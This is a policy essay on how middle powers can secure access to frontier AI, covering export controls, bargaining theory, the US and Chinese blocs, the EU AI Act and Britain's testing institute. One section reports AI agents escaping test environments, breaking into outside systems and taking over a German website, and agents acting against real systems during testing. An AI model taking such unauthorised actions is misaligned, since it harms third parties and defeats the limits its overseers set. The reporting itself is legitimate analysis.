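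Leicht would rather see governments sign agreements with companies than with the US government. If Anthropic had put billions of dollars into a British data centre and promised Britain access to its models, it would not want to break the contract, so it would have a reason to lobby for an exemption if the US government planned to restrict exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, might also lobby for one.

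His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that lobbying would work in a security scare. Reed cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a Korean company that officials accused of ties to China. Leicht replied that commercial parity covers only models the American public can use, and that the government can't be very worried about the security of those. He added that the withdrawal of Fable didn't breach parity because Americans lost it too. Americans did lose it, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American customers from its foreign ones.

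For restricted models such as Mythos, Leicht expects security cooperation to matter more than data centres. Companies and agencies in the host country would have to meet American standards, including on ties to China.

When interviewed in mid-2026, Leicht knew of no deal that guaranteed access to models. The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 included data centres, but that December the US brought food safety standards into the negotiations. OpenAI then backed out of its part, a British branch of its Stargate data-centre programme, citing copyright rules and energy prices. It also partly withdrew from Stargate Norway, which became mainly a Microsoft project. Leicht thought Norway's deal had the beginnings of an exchange of compute for access, but the two sides negotiated it before access became an urgent concern.

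The United Arab Emirates got access to chips rather than guaranteed access to AI models. According to SemiAnalysis, its state-backed company G42 received a quota to import 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year and could keep 20 per cent of them for its own use.

A host is weakest before construction starts, when the company can still leave easily, as OpenAI did. It gains some power once the data centre is running, because the company cannot move the building and the host controls the electricity. That power fades as the chips age, since the host needs American permission to import new ones. A country would therefore do well to get its access guarantee in writing before it grants the permits, and to make later expansion depend on whether the company has kept that guarantee.

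### Why a stronger producer might break its promise

Even a generous deal may not last if one side grows much stronger. The political scientist James Fearon described the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state whose power is rising may sincerely promise to treat a weaker one well, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise once it can get more by breaking it. The weaker state knows this and may prefer to fight now, although both would be better off with a lasting agreement.

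Suppose the two countries in the invented case agree that the producer gets 52.5 and the non-producer 47.5. Superintelligence then makes the deal worth 1,000, but the producer could get 950 on its own because it no longer needs foreign suppliers. The non-producer's fallback is still worth 25. If they bargain again, the producer gets 962.5 and the non-producer 37.5, which is less than the non-producer got before, although there is ten times as much to share. The producer therefore has a strong incentive to reopen the deal.

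Leicht advises middle powers to negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. Fearon's argument implies that signing early is not enough. The safest gains are those a producer can't easily take back, such as chips located in the country, downloaded model weights and trained staff. A promise of access in 2032 is worth much less, unless the producer will still need something from the country then.

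Forethought suggests a more drastic remedy for a late stage of the race. Allies that supplied the US with chips could demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the US withdrew their access to AI. The switches would solve Fearon's problem only if the US could not disable them, and they would expose the US to sabotage or a mistake. It is hard to imagine a president agreeing to this while the US had other choices.

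The commitment problem also gives the weaker side a reason to act too soon. If a chokepoint will be worthless in three years, its owner may be tempted to use it this year. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls restrictions on ASML's exports an appealing "desperation move", even if they might not serve the economic interests of the Netherlands or the EU.

### The threat to turn to China

Forethought argues that middle powers need a credible alternative to the United States, and that China is the only one with frontier AI. If Washington refused them access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. In Nash's formula, this would raise the non-producer's outside option and lower the producer's. Forethought admits the idea is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

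China would pay a great deal for ASML's best machines, which the US has blocked from export to China since 2019. But the US could stop American parts from reaching ASML, so the Dutch might be able to withhold machines from American companies without being able to supply Chinese companies. Chinese models are also months behind American ones, and a government that distrusted American promises would have little reason to trust China's more.

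Threatening to switch to China's side could also lose a country the American access it was trying to protect. American officials treat ties to China as a reason to withhold the most sensitive models, so a country that prepared seriously to switch would look like a security risk. Without that preparation, however, the threat would not be believable. Keeping a Chinese open model in reserve is more practical because it requires no commitment to China.

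### What retaliation could cost

Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort by middle powers could lead Washington to threaten licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors. Washington could also use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. For European countries that rely on American intelligence and support for Ukraine, this threat could outweigh any gains in AI.

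Brookings concludes that middle powers should not use their chokepoints to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes that both sides will show restraint because each needs the other. The Dutch case gives some reason to doubt this, since American officials knew how important ASML was and still did not worry about what the Netherlands might do. A government can avoid public threats and still explain privately, before a crisis, which supplies it would have to review if it lost access to AI.

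Winter-Levy and co-authors think chokepoints are useful in almost every future, and most useful when AI threatens middle powers most. That is also when the US would have the most reason to override chokepoints. A chokepoint is probably better for deterring a complete and lasting cut-off than for winning better terms in ordinary negotiations, where its owner would lose too much by using it.

The fifth premise is therefore true for most countries, which have little that the United States would miss. It is not strictly true for the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, because losing what they supply would severely damage the American AI industry. But none of them has shown that it could withhold those supplies and withstand the American response better than the United States could withstand the loss.

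### Whether partnership makes the dependence worse

Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks bargaining with industrial assets is a mistake. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she attacks Leicht's proposal that European manufacturers should work closely with American laboratories. In her summary, the Americans would supply the models and the Europeans the factories, data and expertise, and each would need the other too much to cheat.

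Caffarra argues that this balance would not last. A model that helps run a factory has to learn about its processes, customers, prices and trade secrets, and the factory comes to depend on the model and the cloud service that hosts it. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she says that the larger share of the profits goes to whoever has the better outside option, and that the manufacturer will no longer have one. She also doubts that long-term contracts would protect the manufacturer, because European businesses that built on American search engines and app stores also expected fair treatment and, in her view, did not get it.

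Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, give a recent example of how hard it is to stay independent. The German translation company DeepL advertised that it processed customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers it would also start using Amazon's cloud, because it needed fast service around the world. Kaltheuner and Saari also warn that if Europe builds its own data centres for running AI, American companies may be the only customers large enough to fill them.

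Leicht answers, in Caffarra's account, that the dependence would be mutual. American companies need places to build and want a share in Europe's industrial growth, so they would lose by breaking the bargain. The comparison with app stores is also imperfect, because two companies control nearly all of that market, whereas several sell frontier models and open models follow a few months behind. Refusing to cooperate would also harm Europe if its factories then fell behind Chinese ones.

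Under Nash's formula, integration raises Europe's share only if it adds more to the total value than it takes away from Europe's outside option, and the disagreement depends on whether it does. Suppose integration reduces that outside option from 25 to 5. If it raises the total value from 100 to 110, Europe's share falls from 47.5 to 42.5. If it raises the total to 140, Europe's share rises to 57.5, although Europe would be left with much less if the partnership ended. This calculation assumes the American side's outside option stays the same, but that option would improve if the laboratory could take what it learned in a German factory to a competitor.

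Caffarra proposes giving Europe better alternatives. The EuroStack plan, which she describes in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe* (2026), aims to have European suppliers meet more of Europe's demand for digital services without shutting out American suppliers. Manufacturers could combine this with a limited form of Leicht's approach. Brookings notes that companies can train shared models without sending raw data outside the factory. A manufacturer could also insist on software that works with several models. It could regularly run a production line on an open model, so that it would know before each contract renewal what it would lose by switching.

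## Siding with one power, spreading the risk, or joining together

A government with little to withhold can still choose its partners. It can commit to one producer state in return for better terms, or buy from both producers so that losing either does less damage. It can also pool its money and industry with other non-producers. Most governments do some of each, but in 2026 the United States began pressing them to pick a side.

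### The United Arab Emirates sides with the United States

Chatham House gives the United Arab Emirates as its example of a country that has committed to one side. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It also agreed to invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

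The UAE got better terms in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, moved it into a more favoured group of countries, so fewer exports to the country need a licence. The bureau's reasons included the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its promises to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, can now import advanced AI chips without a licence, and eight American companies can do the same for their data centres in the UAE.

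Saudi Arabia has done less well than the UAE. In 2025 the United States approved the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN as for G42, but HUMAIN still relies on a licence that Washington can revoke for a single product or user. June Park, a political economist interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), thinks the UAE's closer defence ties help explain the difference. Another reason may be that an American export-control officer is stationed in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities against smuggling.

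The UAE's better terms may not last. The status of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau decides otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. If the two companies have not become American by then, they will have to apply for approval, and the rule does not explain what that would involve. Democrats in Congress want to know whether an Emirati investment of about $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business influenced the chip approvals. They promised to investigate if they won the November elections, and they won, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he doubts Democrats would reverse the policy, because American cloud companies and the Gulf states now rely on each other.

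Siding with the United States has also brought physical danger. Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces, and in April 2026 its armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The campus is near an air base that houses American troops. Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that Emirati officials will now probably spread it over several places and are considering building parts of it underground. After strikes on its UAE data centres in March, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there.

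Chatham House calls the UAE a valued partner rather than a vassal state. That seems fair on chips, since the UAE obtained terms that richer and older American allies might envy. But when the US government cut off foreign users of the AI models Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Emiratis lost access too, a year after their government had sided with the United States.

### The Vassal's Wager

The UAE's deal should pay off within a few years if it pays off at all. A country that expects superintelligence might side with a producer state for a bigger prize, hoping that its patron will build superintelligence first and share the benefits. Some researchers call this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if four things happen:

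1. The patron wins the race.
2. The patron keeps control of the AI it has built.
3. The race does not lead to a major war, for instance because a rival that is about to lose attacks first.
4. The patron still respects its ally once it no longer needs one.

If four independent events have reasonable-sounding chances of 50, 70, 80 and 60 per cent, the chance of all of them happening is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 17 per cent.

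Victory and control are not independent, though. A patron with a large lead is more likely to win, and also more likely to keep control because it has time to be careful. But a patron might instead win because it took risks with safety, which would make control less likely. The table keeps the average chance of each condition the same and changes only how they are related.

| Assumption | Chance of all four |
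|---|---|
| The conditions are independent | 17% |
| A large lead makes control and peace more likely | 22% |
| Carelessness about safety makes winning more likely | 14% |

For the 22 per cent figure, the patron has a large lead half the time, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, a 90 per cent chance of keeping control and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding war. In the other half the race is close, and those chances fall to 20, 50 and 70 per cent. For the 14 per cent figure, a careless patron has an 80 per cent chance of winning but only a 50 per cent chance of keeping control, while a careful one has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of keeping control.

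Even these numbers overstate the benefit of siding with the patron, because a neutral country might also do well if the patron wins. Loss of control or a major war would hurt allies and neutrals alike. If the conditions are independent, there is a 28 per cent chance that the first three all hold. If the patron would then have a 60 per cent chance of respecting an ally and a 45 per cent chance of respecting a neutral country, siding with it raises the chance of a good outcome by only about 4 percentage points.

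Suppose the rival wins in the other half of cases, with the same chances of keeping control and avoiding war. If it would respect a neutral country 45 per cent of the time but its opponent's ally only 30 per cent, siding with the patron loses the country 4 points, which eliminates the gain. Siding with the patron therefore makes sense for a country that is fairly sure who will win, or that expects the patron to reward loyalty more than the rival would punish it.

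The fourth condition is the hardest to secure because an ally cannot enforce a promise against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. This is the most extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. If AI progress levels off before any state gains such an advantage, siding with one power becomes an ordinary alliance again, and the ally keeps some ability to object or leave.

### Hedging in Japan and Singapore

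Hedging means buying from several suppliers and keeping some capacity at home so that no single government can do too much damage. Japan gets most of its computing power and its frontier models from American companies, but it also pays for Japanese-language models for government use and works with domestic companies such as SoftBank. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, says in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) that Japan will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

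Japan is better protected against losing a model than against losing chips. It could replace an American model with a Japanese or Chinese one, but all three would probably run on Nvidia's hardware, so having a second model supplier would do little to help if Japan lost access to Nvidia's chips. Noetra, a Japanese company developing AI for robots with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

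Singapore hedges through diplomacy as well. It was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain pact, and in September 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that it was considering an invitation to join the rival Chinese organisation. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* reports that she called one-to-one comparisons of the two initiatives "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner. Singapore also holds regular talks on digital policy with the American and Chinese governments. Lianhe Zaobao's *新加坡将考虑世界人工智能合作组织邀请* reports that Teo's practical concern was whether technical standards would be compatible, because most companies in Singapore also do business elsewhere.

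Keeping a usable alternative to an AI supplier is expensive. Each supplier has its own APIs and data formats, and staff get used to one system. An agency that wants the option to switch has to connect its software to at least two models, test both on its own work, and repeat the tests whenever either changes. Chatham House warns that a government can become locked in to a supplier gradually, without deciding to. It recommends that governments demand compatible systems when they buy AI and agree on replacement suppliers before they need them.

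Whether a second model is worth the money depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose a tax authority spends £20 million a year keeping a second model ready, which would save it £400 million if the first one disappeared. The second model pays for itself if the chance of losing the first is more than 5 per cent a year. After June 2026, a chance that high seems plausible for the newest American models, though losing one for 19 days would cost far less than losing it for good.

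Hedging can also make every supplier suspicious. American officials reportedly worried about a Korean company's alleged ties to China when they restricted Mythos, and Beijing has similar reasons to distrust a country that works closely with Washington. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to run mixed systems and face no immediate threat that would force them to choose a protector. Japan might disagree about the threat, since it relies on American forces for its defence, and it hedges much more in the models it uses than in its alliances.

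Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, links the choice to what the producers want from AI. If they treat it like oil, a middle power with enough income can buy from both the United States and China. If they treat it like a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, a middle power has to pick a patron, and must be useful and able to keep secrets. He thinks the hardest case would be a mixture, in which the United States restricts its better models while China offers cheaper ones freely. A country that chose the cheaper models might later need the restricted ones.

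Late 2026 looks most like Leicht's mixed case, but that may change. In August, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If both governments restricted their best AI, hedging would protect a country's routine services but not much else.

### Two blocs and a letter

Pax Silica began in December 2025 as a non-binding declaration. Its early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The EU joined in June 2026, after France at first opposed it. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counted 25 signatories by October. Members can take part in shared investment projects for minerals, chips and data centres. In June, 35 countries also signed a mostly symbolic "AI Opportunity Statement" with the United States.

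The following month, China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation on AI and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The 29 founding members included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places over five years. If the founding members share these equally, each will get about 34 places a year.

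Kazakhstan joined both blocs within three weeks. It has minerals and cheap electricity that both powers want. Its government has signed a data-centre deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion, and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Korea Times that China has to court countries outside its circle because the United States already has a powerful network of allies. He said this gives "swing countries" more influence. A country with neither minerals nor a useful location would get less attention.

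The US government did not like Kazakhstan's choice. In August 2026 Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the opportunity statement. In it, officials called Pax Silica a commitment that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether it would change.

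There is still no public evidence that the department sent the letter, but it has openly taken the same position. In a statement quoted in late October, it said that trusted partners in Pax Silica could not also take a substantial part in initiatives with a competing vision for AI. Kazakhstan belonged to both groups at the time and nobody had reported its expulsion, so the policy looks more like a warning than a rule so far.

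On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Singapore, India, Japan and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agreed to set up working groups and to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together. The declaration does not forbid them to join other organisations, and it does not guarantee anyone access to an American model. Most members of Pax Silica, including the EU and Kazakhstan, did not sign.

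WAICO has also grown. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that in November, China's foreign ministry said that 38 countries were now founding members and that China had ratified the agreement. The ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, so members have had little chance to find out how useful it is. For now, countries lose more by annoying Washington than they gain from WAICO itself, but they may also be joining to stay on good terms with China.

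### A club of middle powers

ECFR and Brookings want middle powers to rely more on one another. ECFR argues that a special relationship with one producer is the easiest way to get frontier AI, but that it also lets the producer threaten to withdraw access. It cites Britain, which faced American demands on trade and regulation despite its long alliance with the United States. Since building a rival model is too expensive for any one middle power, ECFR proposes a club led by the EU.

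Members would fund research jointly and share computing power. The EU plans gigafactories that could each hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. Canada or Britain, for example, could pay to use them and open their own public computing systems to Europeans in return. The club would also offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese AI. ECFR would leave regulation out at first, because Japan and India prefer light rules and a dispute over regulation could cause the project to fail.

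Brookings calls its plan "modular sovereignty". Members would build shared capacity in the parts of the supply chain where dependence is most dangerous, and keep buying the rest from the United States or China. They would concentrate on AI for infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and railways, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. For example, a government might not want a Chinese robot running a port, even though Chinese robots are hard to beat on price.

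The plan relies on governments as customers as much as investors. Each government would promise to spend a fixed share of its budget in certain categories on suppliers from member countries. A robotics company with a ten-year contract from several national railways could borrow against it, build the product and improve it with data from the railways. One per cent of what EU public authorities buy would be about €20 billion a year, compared with at most €10 billion of public money in the EU's whole gigafactory tender.

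Most public spending goes on things like roads and medicines, so even 1 per cent for AI would be a big commitment. World Trade Organization rules also limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, with exceptions for security. Brookings admits that a serious effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources offer tens of billions.

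Two European projects give some guidance on how countries could organise a joint effort. Airbus was set up as a company with a budget and firm orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European attempt to link up cloud services, was set up as an association that wrote standards, with little capital and no single party responsible for a product. After years of work it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Another declaration by middle powers would probably have a similar result unless somebody had to deliver something by a set date.

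It is also unclear whether the United States would allow members of Pax Silica to join such a club. Brookings points out that the draft letter never mentions China, so officials could apply its ban on "duplicative" initiatives to a purchasing agreement between Europe and Japan. The State Department's later statement is narrower because it concerns competing visions of superintelligence. A joint order for hospital robots would hardly count as one, but a shared frontier laboratory might well.

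### Why each member is tempted to make its own deal

A club's bargaining power comes from what its members can offer or withhold together. The United States can weaken the other members by giving only one important member better terms than the club does. The invented numbers below show what one country gets, depending on what it and the other members do.

| | The others stay | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
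| The country stays | 40 | 10 |
| The country makes its own deal | 50 | 20 |

A member country gets 10 more by leaving the club, whatever the others do. But if every member leaves, each ends up with 20 instead of 40. Washington would offer 50 to the first important member to leave because that departure would break up the club, and it would have no reason to be so generous afterward. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if no member is disloyal or short-sighted.

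Some members of a club would be more tempted to leave than others. The country whose contribution is hardest to replace would get the best offer, so a club that relied on Dutch lithography or Japanese materials might lose the Netherlands or Japan first. A country that needs American troops or intelligence could find it hard to refuse even a poor offer. Governments also have reason to fear that others are already negotiating, because the last member to leave gets the worst terms. The UAE's special status shows that Washington gives individual countries terms their neighbours lack.

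Brookings proposes to discourage members from leaving by giving access to shared computing power, models and public contracts only to those that keep contributing. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets or endanger the coalition's security. Important decisions would need a large majority rather than unanimity, so that one wavering government could not block them. If a country in the example lost shared assets worth 15 by leaving, its separate deal would be worth only 35, and it would do better to stay as long as the others stayed too.

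A new club has no assets that its members would lose by leaving, so they are most tempted to leave in the first years, when the computing centres are unfinished and the contracts have not yet brought in any money. This is a good reason to start with a few countries that trust each other and to place firm orders early. Brookings suggests building the first project around Noetra, which aims to finish its main robotics model around 2030. But if Washington wanted to stop that project, it might not need to tempt any member to leave, because it could hold up the Nvidia chips.

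## Influence through regulation, testing and international bodies

Non-producer states can also try to influence AI developers directly by setting conditions for selling AI in their markets, testing the models themselves, or agreeing on standards in international bodies. Each route has produced many documents, but it is harder to establish whether any developer has changed what it does as a result.

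### Why foreign developers follow EU rules

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way some EU rules become world standards. The best-known example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes two of her conditions for the effect. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by taking their business elsewhere, and making a separate version for the EU must be difficult or expensive.

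AI meets the first condition fairly well, since OpenAI can't serve European customers without dealing with Europe. Whether it meets the second is disputed. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, writes that a developer's compliance staff can prepare safety documents for Europe alone or documents that regulators elsewhere can use too. Schwab and colleagues cite his argument that AI rules are easier to confine to one market than the GDPR was. Companies obeyed the GDPR worldwide because they had already rebuilt the systems that store and process data. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European regulators the full paperwork, at little extra cost.

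Frontier models may be an exception, because some safety measures change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues also cite a reply by Iradukunda, who argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice all apply to the model. Making a different model for each market would be so expensive that companies would follow the code everywhere.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The strictest rules are for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from cyberattack, and tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta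 has not.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the steps it can now take:

1. It can demand documents and other information.
2. If those are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer has to give access, including to source code if asked.
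3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the EU market.

A developer can offer commitments before the third step, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information or obstructs an evaluation.

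*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal compliance talks as the European Commission's "first tool of choice". The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. In some, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

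Christoph describes the Commission unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The prospect of enforcement may already have helped the EU get access to models. In May 2026 European authorities knew little about Anthropic's Mythos, which only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson then said that once the new powers took effect, the EU would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed. Anthropic made an offer within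 weeks, but it also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to do so.

Days later, the American export-control order cut off all foreign users. The EU's main threat is to bar a model from its market, which is no use when the US government is already keeping the model out.

### Hacking incidents and the exemption for research

The first serious test of the law concerns models that got out of control during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in 2026 Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations during cyber security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des* reports that Claude was supposed to be in a simulated environment, but a configuration error at a testing partner had given it real internet access. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents also took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other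 agents.

Commission officials said that both companies had briefed them on the incidents disclosed in July before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a report on the German case, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told journalists that developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

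Her officials had just sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was studying the answers.

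Both companies may have a good legal defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover these models. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

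The text of the law supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and developers of models with systemic risk must reduce risks from development as well as from use. On the other hand, nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to run a real-world test, and a court might decide that the duty to reduce development risks applies only to models already on sale. If the Commission loses this argument, it will have little power while a developer is first finding out what a new model can do.

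Even if it wins, the law would mostly apply to a test only after something had gone wrong. By late 2026 the AI Act had changed what developers write down and report to Brussels, but the Commission had not fined any of them over the incidents, and there was no public case of it making a company redesign or delay a frontier model.

### How Britain's AI Security Institute gets access

Britain, by contrast, asked for access without passing a law. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The AI Safety Institute opened that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Schwab and colleagues point out that it still has no legal mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

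Its tests measure what a model can do, how easily someone can get round the model's safeguards, and how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it ("human uplift"). Developers get free testing from specialists who can draw on government knowledge of biological and cyber threats, some of it secret. Working well with a government testing body may also help a company argue that new laws are unnecessary.

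Some developers have changed their products as a result. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes. Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a way around its safeguards that worked for many kinds of harmful request. It rebuilt part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. These are the clearest examples of a non-producer state changing a developer's conduct, though the companies chose to publicise them and American testers also contributed. Both examples concern the safeguards on models that the companies had already decided to release.

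The institute's access depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to delay the institute's access to new models, and Britain had no law to invoke. A legal right to test models might not have prevented the delay, since the companies would still have had to deal with their own government. Such a right could also make the companies less open. They now voluntarily show the institute unreleased models, which the EU may have no right to see.

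Outside testing also has risks. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times across ten test runs.

### The network of institutes

Several governments have set up similar institutes, and in November 2024 they launched an international network in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph says the network is developing shared evaluation methods and common standards for documents.

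The network has also run joint tests. In one, led by Singapore, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Testing open models required no developer's permission. It also let smaller members contribute people who can judge answers in their own language, whom the big laboratories often lack. Britain's institute went further, testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public.

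A shared method does not give anyone the power to act on a bad result. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. They suggest that other governments could make use of that power by recording serious AI incidents in the categories the EU's code uses and passing the records to the AI Office, which can question the developer. They also warn that in such partnerships, the side with more resources tends to set the agenda.

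### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain started a series of international AI summits in 2023. The table gives the main official results and what AI companies promised at each.

| Summit | What governments agreed | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Several leading developers accepted government testing before release |
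| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science | 16 companies undertook to publish safety frameworks and hold back models they could not make safe enough |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories backed inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain refused to sign | No comparable joint promise on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Leading developers said they would share data on how people use AI and improve tests in more languages |

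The Seoul promises had the most visible effect. Each company promised to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks, so the summit deserves little credit for theirs. The deadline was the Paris summit, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks during it or in the days before, which suggests the summits hurried them. But the companies chose their own thresholds and can change them. Some signatories missed the deadline, and no government could punish them for it.

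Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Although developers don't have to follow it, the report gives governments without their own experts a useful shared account of the risks. After Seoul, the summits focused less on extreme risks and more on investment and access. That suited many poorer countries, which worried mainly about being excluded, but it left less time to negotiate over what developers do.

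### The United Nations and small states

Unlike the network of institutes, the United Nations gives every country a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence relevant to policy, without telling governments what to do. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI and schedules the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

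In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote shows that many countries want a say, but US opposition is the main problem with this route because most frontier developers are American. Neither body can inspect a model or require anything of a company, and no developer has announced a change in its practices because of either one.

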